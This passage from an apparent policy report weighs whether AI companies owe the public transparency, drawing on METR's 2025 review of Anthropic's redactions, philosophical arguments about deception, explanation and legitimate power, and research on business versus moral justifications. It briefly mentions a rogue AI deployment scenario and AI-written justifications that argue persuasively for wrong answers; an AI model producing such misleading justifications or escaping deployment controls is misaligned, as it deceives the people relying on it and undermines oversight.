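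Byrne's distinction is a good one, because members of Parliament don't build rival models. The remaining objection is that they or their staff might leak the material. This could justify a secure reading room or a limit on copies, but a company that refuses every such arrangement is relying on more than the danger from rivals. Confidential access would still provide only part of what Cotra wants. Officials with the expertise could challenge an evaluator's reasoning, but outside scientists and rival companies that wanted to learn better safety methods would see nothing new.

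A third party could also decide what a company may redact. METR came close to this role in its 2025 review. It examined the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden evidence on the differences between its models, and Anthropic added more detail. But METR could only comment and recommend, and an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill for its next assessment would find it hard to overrule that company.

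A better arbiter would not depend on the companies for access or income, and could order them to publish. It might let them remove details that show how to build or attack a model, but not details that only show how dangerous the model is. When evidence shows both, the arbiter could require a summary, as METR recommended in 2025. It could also set a date for the secrecy to end. If Anthropic's training data from October 2026 would speed up its rivals, it would do so only until they caught up, and the safety argument for keeping it secret would then be much weaker.

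## Do AI companies have a duty to be transparent?

AI companies owe people some information even when disclosing it loses money, but different people are entitled to different parts of it. Williams-Jones, in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, holds that transparency is first an ethical obligation to the public and second a tool for building trust. There are at least four arguments for such an obligation, based on honesty, people's ability to stand up for themselves, the limits of legitimate power, and a combination of ordinary moral duties.

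### When silence deceives

The simplest argument has two premises that most people would accept:

1. It is wrong to deceive people about something that matters to their decisions.
2. A company can deceive people by staying silent as well as by lying.

A company must speak up where its silence would deceive, but deciding when it would is difficult. Gresham College's *Breaking Democracy*, a lecture on disinformation, distinguishes deception from both secrecy and ignorance, since people can keep a secret without misleading anyone. A developer that says nothing about its training compute leaves readers ignorant of the figure without giving them a false one.

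A company's silence can reasonably be called deceptive when people hold a false belief that affects their decisions, the company knows this, and its own conduct led them to the belief. Suppose a company gives its telephone agent a human name and a voice that hesitates and clears its throat. Callers will think they are talking to a person, even if the agent never claims to be one. The company designed the voice, so it has to correct the mistake.

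The same test applies to a system card that reports 20 good results and leaves out the worst one. Every sentence in the card may be true, but readers will take the results as a fair sample. Perfectly sceptical readers would not be deceived, but many people in the experiment by Jin and colleagues were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. A company that leaves out a bad result because it expects readers not to notice is deceiving them.

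A duty not to deceive governs the impression a company gives and doesn't require it to tell the public everything it knows. A critic could object that this rewards companies for saying less, since a developer that publishes no system card can't mislead anyone with a selective one. The objection is partly right, but a company can hardly sell a product without giving some impression of it. If it advertises a model for reading contracts, customers will assume that the model reads contracts tolerably well.

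The company owes the correction to whoever would otherwise be misled, whether that is a few customers or the whole public. Losing sales does not excuse withholding it, because sales that depend on a false belief are what the company would gain by deceiving people. The company has a better excuse for withholding details that would endanger others, such as how to bypass a model's safeguards. Even then, it can usually say that it is withholding something, as METR did when it listed the evidence it could not discuss.

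### Explaining decisions to the people they affect

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a system called IMPACT to identify bad teachers. It relied on a complex, proprietary model, and the teachers it cost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers and to find their way through the rules.
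2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that people can't avoid.
3. Only explanations protect it adequately.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to meet them, and challenging mistakes. The institutions people can't avoid include courts, welfare agencies, and private bodies that control something people need, such as credit.

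The third premise is not obvious, because people can sometimes challenge a decision with much less than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most applicants would not have known what the score was supposed to measure or whether the employer had a good reason to use it.

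Decision-makers therefore owe people a general explanation of the rules, the reasons for them, and what usually helps someone meet them. They don't owe everyone the computer code or an individual report. In Australia, an automated system wrongly flagged many welfare claimants as owing money because it spread their yearly income evenly across the year. After campaigners publicised this method, seasonal workers could show that their debts were mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had processed their files. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts, similar to welfare caseworkers.

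The hardest problem for this argument is that an explanation of a complex model may be accurate or comprehensible, but not both. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that people who want explanations are asking for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

Vredenburgh's reply depends on what is at stake. If a decision could seriously harm someone or deny them something they are entitled to, the institution should not use a system whose rules that person has no chance to understand. If the decision distributes benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves all applicants equally well placed. If little is at stake, nobody has a right to an explanation. This is a good reply, but an institution that gives up an opaque system may also give up some accuracy, and it will then treat some people incorrectly whom the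 opaque system would have treated correctly.

The duty to explain a decision falls first on the bank, employer or agency that makes it. An AI developer's duty is to give these customers enough information to do so. This could include the factors the model uses and where it tends to fail. People rarely need to know a model's training compute to contest a refused loan. Vredenburgh asks whether anyone could reasonably object to the burdens of providing explanations. The expense of writing a personal report for every applicant is therefore a valid objection, but the need to protect a trade secret is a much weaker one. Vredenburgh thinks that if people have a right to explanation, trade secret law may need to change.

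### Accounting for power

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the people whom a decision affects. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the powerful owe explanations above all to the political community as a whole. By power, Lazar means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same in return. People govern when they settle and enforce the rules by which an institution works. The argument then runs as follows:

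1. Those who govern should pursue good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to govern in the first place.
2. Some companies govern people through AI.
3. Nobody can meet these standards in secret, because the governed must be able to check that their rulers are meeting them.

Such companies must therefore be able to explain how they use their power. The third premise is stronger than the claim that secrecy helps rulers get away with abuse. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of the result. When a constable orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether they're an impostor. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give the constables any authority, rather than giving them authority and hiding it.

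Kant proposed a related test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it would not work once everyone knew of it. One of Kant's examples is a ruler who promises to help another state but intends to break the promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. If the ruler announced this intention, nobody would rely on the promise.

If an AI developer had a policy of publishing safety results except when they would hurt sales, the policy would fail Kant's test, because readers who knew about it would treat every gap in a system card as bad news. A policy of withholding instructions for attacking a model passes, because it works just as well when everyone knows about it. But Kant warned that passing the test doesn't prove a policy is just. A ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway, and a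 company without serious competitors might be able to do the same.

Lazar accepts that the argument applies only to companies that govern people. This may exclude most AI companies, since a law firm that dislikes one model can buy another. But Lazar thinks it is common for companies to govern. Social media companies use AI to decide which posts to remove and what information people see, and chatbot developers decide which requests their models will refuse. Users have agreed to the companies' terms, but Lazar gives this little weight, because avoiding digital services altogether would mean giving up too much to be a reasonable alternative.

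The argument can also extend to risk. A serious version of the rogue deployment METR described could harm people who had never used an AI company's products. When a developer writes a safety framework, it in effect decides how much of this danger everyone else must accept. This isn't quite governing in Lazar's sense, but the people exposed to the danger have a similar complaint if they can't find out what the rules are or whether the company follows them. On this view, the silent revisions Zhu describes are objectionable even when they strengthen a framework, because outsiders can't hold a company to rules it has changed without telling them.

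A company with this kind of power has a duty to publish its rules, name the people who make its decisions, and give evidence that they follow the rules. It doesn't have to explain the mathematics of its models, as long as a reasonably competent citizen could judge whether it is using its power properly. Anthropic has published a "constitution" of written principles for its model Claude, which Lazar calls a step forward, though he notes that outsiders still can't see how Claude applies them. *Transparency for AI systems* proposes telling the public which values a system's designers considered and how well the finished system realises them.

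Sometimes publication would defeat a legitimate purpose, as when an army uses AI against an enemy. In such cases, Lazar would have the army explain itself to elected representatives in a secure setting. Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for much the same arrangement when he requested a confidential copy of METR's assessment. A good reason for secrecy can therefore justify limiting who sees the information, but rarely withholding it from everyone.

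### A duty that other duties can outweigh

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic moral duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he called these duties *prima facie*, meaning that each one always counts in favour of an action, but a weightier duty can override it. If you break an appointment with a friend to help accident victims, you do the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation. Ross's view is a form of ethical intuitionism because he thought people can recognise the basic duties by reflection, without deriving them from a single principle.

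Transparency isn't on Ross's list of duties, but intuitionists can derive it from duties that are on the list or close to it. Useful knowledge benefits people, and withholding it can be unjust, especially if they need it to defend themselves. People who accept power over others also arguably promise to be open about how they use it. Together, these duties give a company a standing reason to inform people who have some connection with its systems, so it needs a justification for staying silent.

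Parts of this derivation are weak. A private company may never have promised openness, and a duty to benefit people doesn't settle whether it should spend money on publishing a report or donate it to a hospital. The argument is much stronger when a company has promised to be open. Google, for example, owed the public a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had promised to publish such reports.

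Intuitionists weigh a duty of transparency against other duties. If a journalist asks the police how drivers could stop an automatic camera from reading their number plates, the police can reasonably refuse, because the answer would help criminals escape and the journalist loses little without it. A defendant who asks the police what information went into a score predicting whether he will reoffend has a far stronger claim, because he may go to prison for longer if he can't challenge the score. For close cases, the philosopher Robert Audi, who combines Ross's duties with Kant's ethics, suggests preferring the option that avoids treating anyone merely as a means. Refusing the defendant would come close to treating him that way.

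One objection is that if any duty can outweigh transparency, a company can always find one that does, such as its obligations to shareholders or staff. Intuitionists answer that an outweighed duty still applies, so a company with good reason not to publish must still do what it can, for instance by describing what it has left out, showing the full text to independent experts, or publishing it once the danger has passed. If it does none of these things, it probably wasn't weighing the duty at all. But the company is still judging its own case, so review by independent experts matters more under intuitionism than under theories with firmer rules.

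Intuitionists are also more willing than Lazar to accept commercial excuses for secrecy. A company that published its software in enough detail for rivals to reproduce it would lose the value of something it had built, and intuitionists can count this loss as a harm. That could justify keeping a training method secret, but not hiding how often the resulting model fails, since nobody can copy a model from its error rate.

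### Does disclosure make companies honest?

Onora O'Neill takes honesty very seriously, but doubts that transparency does much to secure it. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of the BBC's Reith Lectures, O'Neill grants that transparency destroys secrecy, but thinks it may do little to limit deception and may even encourage it. In a passage quoted in Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance*, O'Neill says that head teachers and employers who know that others will read their references may write bland, uninformative ones.

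Published targets also give organisations a reason to raise their scores in the easiest way. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, describes how targets gave schools reason to choose easier examinations and hospitals reason to favour the procedures that shortened their waiting lists fastest. An AI developer whose readers compare safety scores has the same reason to choose an easy test.

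Nguyen also argues that experts who have to justify themselves to outsiders may stop acting on reasons that outsiders wouldn't understand. For years, the watchdog Charity Navigator rated charities largely by the share of donations that reached the people they served. Charities responded by cutting overheads, sometimes until they could no longer hire the specialists they needed. A safety team might similarly abandon a subtle investigation in favour of a test that produces a simple number. Nguyen still thinks transparency is worth these harms when the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

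These criticisms are reasons to doubt that a company fulfils its duty simply by publishing a lot. They don't weaken the duty not to deceive, which a company can break in a 200-page system card as easily as in an advertisement. If O'Neill is right, the company owes its readers an honest account that they can assess, and a shorter document might serve them better. Bowen (2025) argues similarly about the ethics of corporate communication, preferring truthfulness and well-intentioned disclosure to what she calls "amoral transparency".

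### Is it enough to show that a decision is correct?

A more radical challenge is that people don't need to know how an AI system reached a decision, only whether the decision is right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that justify the act. An explanation gives the reasons that move, not the reasons that justify. If an AI system allocates donated organs, patients can't tell from even a perfect account of its calculations whether the allocation is fair. To judge fairness, they need a moral argument about who should receive an organ.

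Babic and colleagues also deny that trust requires understanding. Scientists don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but doctors and patients trust it because it has passed trials and they trust the institutions that approve it. Nobody would trust an organ allocation system that penalised people for driving red sports cars, even if it did so openly.

The same reasoning applies to other supposed benefits of transparency. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application partly because of the applicant's postcode. Telling the applicant this helps him little, because the postcode may stand in for something relevant, such as local house prices, or something irrelevant, such as race. He needs to know whether the bank had good grounds for the refusal in order to challenge it, and he needs a reasonable standard he can meet in order to do better next time. Auditors can look for unfair treatment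 by comparing the grounds the bank gives to similar applicants.

Lazar answers that a justification shows that a decision was right, but not that the decision-maker followed proper procedures or had the authority to make it. The comparison with medicine is also too favourable to AI. Researchers can test a drug in trials, but when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an AI system predicts another crime, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Doctors also usually want what their patients want, while many companies have interests that conflict with those of the people they affect.

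Justifications can also mislead, because an AI system that writes one after making its decision may argue persuasively for a wrong answer. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations did not help people spot wrong advice, though supporters of the approach hope that experts will notice the bad reasoning.

The challenge mainly concerns the inner workings of models, which are a small part of what AI companies could disclose. Babic and colleagues say that people can trust a model if it is both reliable and justifiable. But outsiders can't know that a model is reliable unless someone tests it and tells them the result. The argument therefore strengthens the case for publishing error rates, even though it weakens the case for explaining every calculation.

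### Do these duties reduce to their effects?

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead of relying on a right to explanation. A more general version of this view holds that every duty of transparency exists only because of its good effects. On this view, honesty matters because it helps people choose well, explanations because they reduce mistakes, and accountability because it prevents abuse. If so, a duty-based reason to disclose is just a public-benefit reason, and it should lapse whenever disclosure does no good.

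This is partly true of Vredenburgh's right, which exists to protect an interest. Vredenburgh concedes that explaining why someone has lost a benefit is useless if they have no way to appeal. But the interest belongs to each person separately, so an agency can't refuse one claimant an explanation just because the money would do slightly more good elsewhere.

Lazar resists the reduction more firmly, arguing that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator because they are not the dictator's equals. On this view, being able to check on those in power is part of living as equals, so its value doesn't depend on whether the checks uncover anything. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, and it is hard to see what further argument would settle the matter.

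The dispute makes less difference in practice than one might expect. Suppose a bank let each clerk decide whether a borrower needed to know the interest rate. Clerks with sales targets would often decide that the borrower didn't. Someone who cares only about effects can therefore favour a strict rule that clerks must tell every borrower the rate, including those who would have signed anyway. Similarly, AI companies are likely to overestimate the benefits of their own silence, so a firm duty to disclose may have better effects than deciding case by case. A company that accepts the duty for this reason still has to resist acting like Hume's "sensible knave", who generally follows a rule but breaks it when he would gain by doing so.

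### The contract test again

These arguments give different answers about the developer whose model makes a mistake in one contract out of eight.

| Argument | What the developer owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving | The error rate, if customers think the model is more accurate than it is | Law firms that use the model or are thinking of buying it |
| Informed self-advocacy | Nothing yet, because law firms can choose another product | Nobody yet |
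| Accounting for power | Nothing yet, because the developer doesn't govern the firms | Nobody yet |
| Prima facie duty | The error rate and enough about the test to interpret it | Law firms first, then their clients, with a weaker duty to the public |

The developer might satisfy the duty not to deceive by writing privately to each firm. But if its next system card reports many other tests and omits this one, the card will mislead prospective customers too. To avoid that, the developer would have to include the result or say openly that it doesn't publish its results on contracts.

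Now suppose a city's housing office starts using the same model to read tenancy agreements, and automatically sends an eviction warning to anyone who seems to have missed a payment date. Tenants can't avoid the housing office, and some will receive warnings because the model misread a date. All tenants now have a right to know how the office makes these decisions and how to contest them. The city's residents are entitled to know who approved the system and what evidence they had that it worked. The housing office owes most of this information, but can't provide it unless the developer discloses the error rate. The model and the test haven't changed, but more people have a claim to the test result because of how the office uses the model.

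The arguments differ more over whom the developer must inform than over which reasons justify withholding information. Under all of them, the developer may keep its clients' confidential contracts out of the report. If forgers could use the results to hide a clause from the model, the developer may also withhold the details until it has fixed the fault, as long as it warns the firms in the meantime. None of the arguments justifies silence merely because disclosure would reduce sales.

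### Whose costs count

A duty can give way to some costs but not to lost profit, because people don't have an equal claim to every dollar. Suppose that publishing the error rate would cost the developer $2 million. It would lose $1.5 million because some firms would choose another product if they knew the truth, and $500,000 because rivals would copy its testing method. The developer has no claim to the $1.5 million, because it could earn that money only by keeping its customers misinformed. It has some claim to the $500,000, because it paid to develop the test. But it can protect that money by publishing the error rate without the method, so this loss excuses it only from disclosing the method.

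Suppose also that most of the lawyers check every contract by hand, so the disclosure would save the firms and their clients only $100,000. A company that valued other people's money exactly as much as its own would now stay silent, because $100,000 is less than $2 million. But if it recognised a duty not to deceive, it would still tell the firms, because they are paying for a product that is worse than they believe.

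Losses from disclosure can matter morally when they are large and fall on other people. If disclosing a model's errors would bankrupt the developer, its staff would lose their jobs and its customers would lose a service they depend on. That might justify waiting a few weeks while the developer repaired the model or helped its customers find a replacement, but it wouldn't justify selling the model to new customers in the meantime without telling them about the errors.

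## Do commitments made on principle last longer than those made for gain?

Nobody has shown that commitments made on principle generally last longer than those made for gain. Moral argument can establish that lost sales don't excuse a company from a duty, but not that companies that speak of duties behave differently from others. Research on diversity policies, social responsibility and fines gives some reasons to expect a difference and some to doubt one.

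No known study tests whether the reason an AI company gives for a disclosure affects how long the disclosure lasts. The nearest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which uses 30 indicators to score how well companies have kept their promises to the US government. The companies signed much the same promises, so the scores can't be used to compare the effects of different reasons. The scores also depend on public evidence, so a company that kept a promise privately could score badly. All other research applies to AI transparency only by analogy.

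### Why a business case can run out

An organization that adopts a policy for profit has a reason to end it if the policy loses money. Noon (2007), in *The fatal flaws of diversity and the business case for ethnic minorities*, made this objection to the claim that employers should treat ethnic minorities fairly because it is good for business. Suppose a shop's customers prefer to deal with white staff. The business case then gives the shop a reason to discriminate, but if equal treatment is a human right, the shop still owes it to every applicant.

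A business case can also fail when people carry it from one setting to another. Powell and Johns point out that the original claim was that American companies would make more money if they employed more people from ethnic minorities. Supporters then stretched it to cover Britain's National Health Service, which doesn't exist to make a profit, and even representation in parliament. The business case for AI transparency could be stretched in the same way. IBM's customers may well reward it for disclosing its training data, but that is little evidence that a company selling image generators to the public would gain by doing the same.

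Some observers think a weak business case contributed to the recent retreat from diversity programmes. Sekou Bermiss, a professor of strategy quoted by Michigan Public (2025), argues that many companies rushed into promises after the murder of George Floyd without thinking through the costs, and that some relied too much on the prospect of financial rewards. This fits Noon's argument, but it is one scholar's interpretation and doesn't compare these companies with any that made the same promises on principle.

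Other companies kept their programmes for commercial reasons. In 2025 a senior executive at Delta Air Lines said the airline was standing by its commitments because they were "actually critical to our business" (Fortune, 2025). This is consistent with Noon's argument, since Delta still believed the policy was good for business.

### Believing in the business case without acting on it

Campaigners often assume that executives will invest in social responsibility once they believe it pays. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-foundations of CSR*, tested this assumption in four studies of executives and students. They used a prediction game to measure how strongly participants believed that social responsibility pays, and compared the results with participants' views of the market economy and their willingness to support socially responsible projects.

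IESE Insight's *Social responsibility*, a summary from Hafenbrädl's business school, reports that people who thought the market system was fair were more likely to believe that social responsibility pays, but no more likely to act on that belief. The researchers favour the explanation that people who see the existing system as fair feel less guilt and moral outrage, the feelings that move executives to act. In their view, this lack of indignation offsets any encouragement from the business case.

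If AI executives are similar, a chief executive could sincerely say that transparency builds trust and still decline to pay for it. But the research covers whether people take up a cause, not how long they stick with it. It also doesn't show that the business case is useless, because the same executives might have done even less without it.

### How audiences respond to the two kinds of reason

Most large American companies that explain why they value diversity say that it improves their performance. In *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, Georgeac and Rattan (2023) used an algorithm to classify companies' statements and found this business case far more often than a "fairness case", which presents diversity as the right thing to do. More than 80% of the Fortune 500 made the business case, according to London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring*.

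Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments with 2,530 people. Gay, bisexual and transgender professionals who read a company's business case for diversity expected to feel less at home there than those who read a fairness case, and were less attracted to the company as a result. They also found similar effects on belonging among women in science and engineering and among Black students. The researchers think the business case makes people worry that the organisation will see them as members of a group.

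Universities can also justify diversity instrumentally, for example by saying that it enriches students' education, or morally, by saying that it is a matter of justice. Starck, Sinclair and Shelton (2021), in *How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes*, showed both kinds of statement to 179 White and 171 Black Americans, along with a control statement about a varied curriculum. Participants rated how positively they felt about each university, with higher numbers meaning more positive feelings.

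| Participants | Instrumental reason | Moral reason | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Black | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.66 |

The researchers also coded the websites of 188 universities. Most used both kinds of language, but 56% leaned towards instrumental reasons, which White Americans preferred, and 34% towards moral ones.

Starck and colleagues also compared the websites with graduation rates, which comes closer to measuring what a commitment achieves. At universities that used little moral language, the Black graduation rate was about 2.7 percentage points lower for each extra point of instrumental language on a four-point scale. This relationship was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and it disappeared at universities that used more moral language. White students' graduation rates were not related to either kind of reason. Starck and colleagues doubt that the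 statements themselves lowered graduation rates, and think it more likely that the statements reflect a university's culture.

This research suggests who might defend a policy, though none of it measures how long a policy lasts. Instrumental reasons appeal to people whose support the institution already wants, and moral reasons to those it is supposed to protect. An AI developer that promotes its system cards only as a selling point may therefore find that few people besides its customers defend them when they become less detailed.

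Dropping a commitment can also damage an organisation's reputation. In four experiments with 1,375 Black Americans, participants thought an organisation that had removed or weakened its diversity statement was less sincerely opposed to prejudice than one that had kept it, even when they knew other organisations were doing the same. This gives a self-interested company some reason to keep a commitment it would not make today, if people would notice the change.

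### The day-care fines

Psychologists and economists have found that a payment or penalty sometimes weakens people's other motives for doing the same thing, an effect called motivation crowding. If this also happens to companies, rewarding transparency could leave them less willing to be transparent once the reward stops.

The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) spent four weeks counting parents who arrived late. Six randomly chosen centres then began charging parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. After 12 weeks, these centres dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

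| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Fining parents who picked their children up late from daycare roughly doubled lateness, and removing the fine didn't bring it back down. Gneezy and Rustichini, who ran the study, offered two explanations but could not decide between them.

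One explanation is that parents learned from the fine how the centres would respond to lateness. Their contract didn't specify a penalty, so they may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. The fine suggested that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and parents still knew this after the fine was removed. Selfish parents would behave the same way, so this explanation doesn't require parents to have felt less obliged to be on time.

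The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, parents saw a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour that they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt entitled to buy as much of it as they liked. They went on treating it as a service when the price fell to zero, and the researchers phrase this rule as "once a commodity, always a commodity". Only this explanation involves crowding out a sense of duty.

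In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres and got the same result, though this time lateness rose significantly further after the fine ended. They also tracked individual families and found that the increase was largest among those who had often been late to begin with. Fines may therefore do most to weaken the sense of obligation in people who were already lax. But in a donation experiment by other researchers, private incentives reduced motivation most among the more generous donors, so it isn't clear who is most affected.

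A fine in France had the opposite effect. In 2013 the town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, a drop of roughly 40%. The town had consulted parents first, and explained the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

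Any of these features could account for the difference, and there was no comparison group because every centre adopted the fine at once. Lateness was also much rarer in France to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups compared with nearly 5% in Haifa. But the result suggests that a penalty need not destroy a norm if those who impose it explain whom the behaviour harms.

Online surveys that described the day-care problem to Americans also failed to reproduce the original result. People said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would go back to their old habits once it ended. People may respond differently to a real fine than they say they would to an imaginary one, so the surveys don't refute the Haifa experiments, but they make it risky to treat those experiments as a general law.

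### Could paying for openness weaken a sense of duty?

Suppose ten AI developers could publish the error rates of their models, and four do so because they think they owe it to their customers. A group of hospitals then offers a bonus to any developer that publishes, and eight do. Some years later the hospitals withdraw the bonus. If the number publishing falls back to four, the bonus has done no lasting harm, but if it falls to two, the bonus has crowded out a sense of duty. An observer could tell which had happened only by knowing how many developers published before the bonus.

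The best evidence on what happens after a payment ends comes from conservation. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources made 44,540 decisions about whether to conserve them. Payments increased conservation on average, and the researchers found no sign of crowding out after the payments ended. They warn that the design of these experiments may limit how well the results apply to real schemes.

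*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which an employer offered a wage and a worker chose how much effort to make. Incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after employers had stopped using them, mostly because employers then offered lower wages. Workers responded to any given wage much as before. The equivalent for AI would be customers who got used to buying disclosure through contracts and stopped showing goodwill to companies that offered it freely. Developers might then disclose less without having lost any sense of duty.

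The size and kind of reward may matter too. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than students who were offered nothing for correct answers. Students collecting money for charity also raised less when they were offered a small payment than when they got no reward, but raised more when the reward was not money. If companies respond like these students, public recognition for a good system card would be safer than a token payment for publishing one.

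But companies differ from parents and students in that they usually have commercial motives for disclosure from the start, so a bonus may have little sense of duty to displace. The risk is more plausible for the engineers and researchers who write the disclosures. If their managers begin to describe the system card as a sales document, those who worked on it out of conscience may put less effort into it.

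### What principles can't do alone

Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *The Money or the Morals?*, found that employees who wanted managers to act on a social issue could use moral language effectively if they connected it to the company's own values. An engineer who tells a developer that it owes law firms an honest error rate may therefore get further if the developer has already publicly committed to honesty, even if the executives who approved that commitment mainly wanted good publicity.

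Rewards can also motivate people who don't act on principle. In *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, Yoon and Woolley ran three experiments with 2,203 adults and a field study of 22,468 people in an alumni donation campaign. Making an incentive more prominent was more effective when people had little desire to help others than when they had a strong desire to help.

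A company's leaders probably include some who support transparency on principle and some who support it for gain. Suppose five executives vote on whether to publish system cards. Two believe the public is owed them, two support them because customers ask for them, and one is opposed. The proposal passes four to one. If customers stop asking, a new vote fails three to two, even though nobody's principles have changed. The principled executives needed the commercial argument to win but can't rely on it, so their best hope is to convince one of their colleagues while customers are still asking.

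### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI principles show that a company can make real sacrifices for a principle for years and still drop it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

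In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The principles may have given Google a reason to turn down a lucrative customer, or only an honourable way to leave a competition it might have lost.

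In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In a note on the original 2018 post, Google said only that it had updated its principles, so readers had to compare the two versions to see that it had dropped the weapons pledge.

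The pledge concerned what Google would build rather than what it would disclose, but it counts against the idea that commitments made on principle are permanent. It lasted more than six years, while Google's diversity reports, which the company had justified by their usefulness, lasted 11. Google justified dropping the pledge on moral rather than commercial grounds, citing the security of democracies, which many people sincerely regard as more important than keeping one company out of the arms business. A company that no longer wants to honour one principle can often find another to justify what it now prefers.

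### Companies that state principles may be different

Even if companies did maintain disclosures longer when they justified them on principle, that justification might not be the cause. Companies that talk about duty may also have different leaders, owners, staff or customers, and any of these differences could keep a disclosure going.

*The Political Economy of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (McCarty and Steel, 2026) analysed almost 1.7 million securities filings by 15,105 listed companies. The political ideology of a company's leaders strongly predicted whether it made diversity commitments. So did ownership by the three largest asset managers, during the years when those investors publicly supported diversity programmes. Federal contractors retreated further from these commitments in 2025 than other companies did, but the retreat was broad.

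Companies that describe disclosure as a duty could continue it more often than others even if the statement itself has no effect. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI developers have cautious leaders, and that 80 of these cautious companies describe disclosure as a duty, compared with 20 of the other 100. When disclosure becomes expensive, 90% of the cautious companies continue and 50% of the others do, whatever they had said. Among the companies that spoke of duty, 82% continue (72 cautious ones and 10 others), compared with 58% of those that didn't (18 cautious ones and 40 others). The gap of 24 percentage points arises because the cautious companies are more likely both to speak of duty and to continue disclosing.

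In this example, leaders' stated reasons have no effect on how long disclosures last, but what they care about may well matter. The comparison would therefore be misleading about the effect of stated reasons, but still consistent with the view that sincere motives make disclosures last.

Random assignment would solve the selection problem. *Employee Reactions to Company Policy Change* (2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that comes fairly close. The researchers intend to tell up to 250 working adults that a company is either abandoning or expanding its sustainability policy, and to randomly assign them a business or moral explanation. They will then measure whether people report their working hours honestly and whether they would want to leave. The experiment should show how employees react to a policy change, but not which kind of reason makes a policy last.

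The researchers had also planned to test diversity policies, but dropped that part after a preliminary study in which people with managerial experience made substantially different decisions about diversity and sustainability. Managers' decisions about diversity may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat AI transparency.

A more direct experiment would ask managers to commit to a disclosure and randomly assign them to write either a moral or a commercial justification for it. The researchers would then make the disclosure expensive and count how many managers in each group kept it. Outside the laboratory, researchers could look for a single company that had justified one disclosure by duty and another by sales, and compare what happened when both became equally expensive. The company's leaders, owners and customers would be the same for both disclosures, so differences in these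 could not explain why one lasted longer.

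## Does a legal obligation keep disclosure in place?

A legal obligation can keep a disclosure going long after it stops benefiting the company, whatever the company's reasons for making it. But the obligation covers only the information that legislators thought to specify, and it works only if someone enforces it. It also needs political support, so a compulsory disclosure can end because legislators, rather than the company, have changed their minds.

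### Why some disclosure laws grow and others decay

The US federal government adopted 133 policies between 1996 and 2005 requiring companies or public agencies to disclose information about their performance, according to The American Prospect. Some policies of this kind improve for decades, while others become a formality. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied six American cases to find out why.

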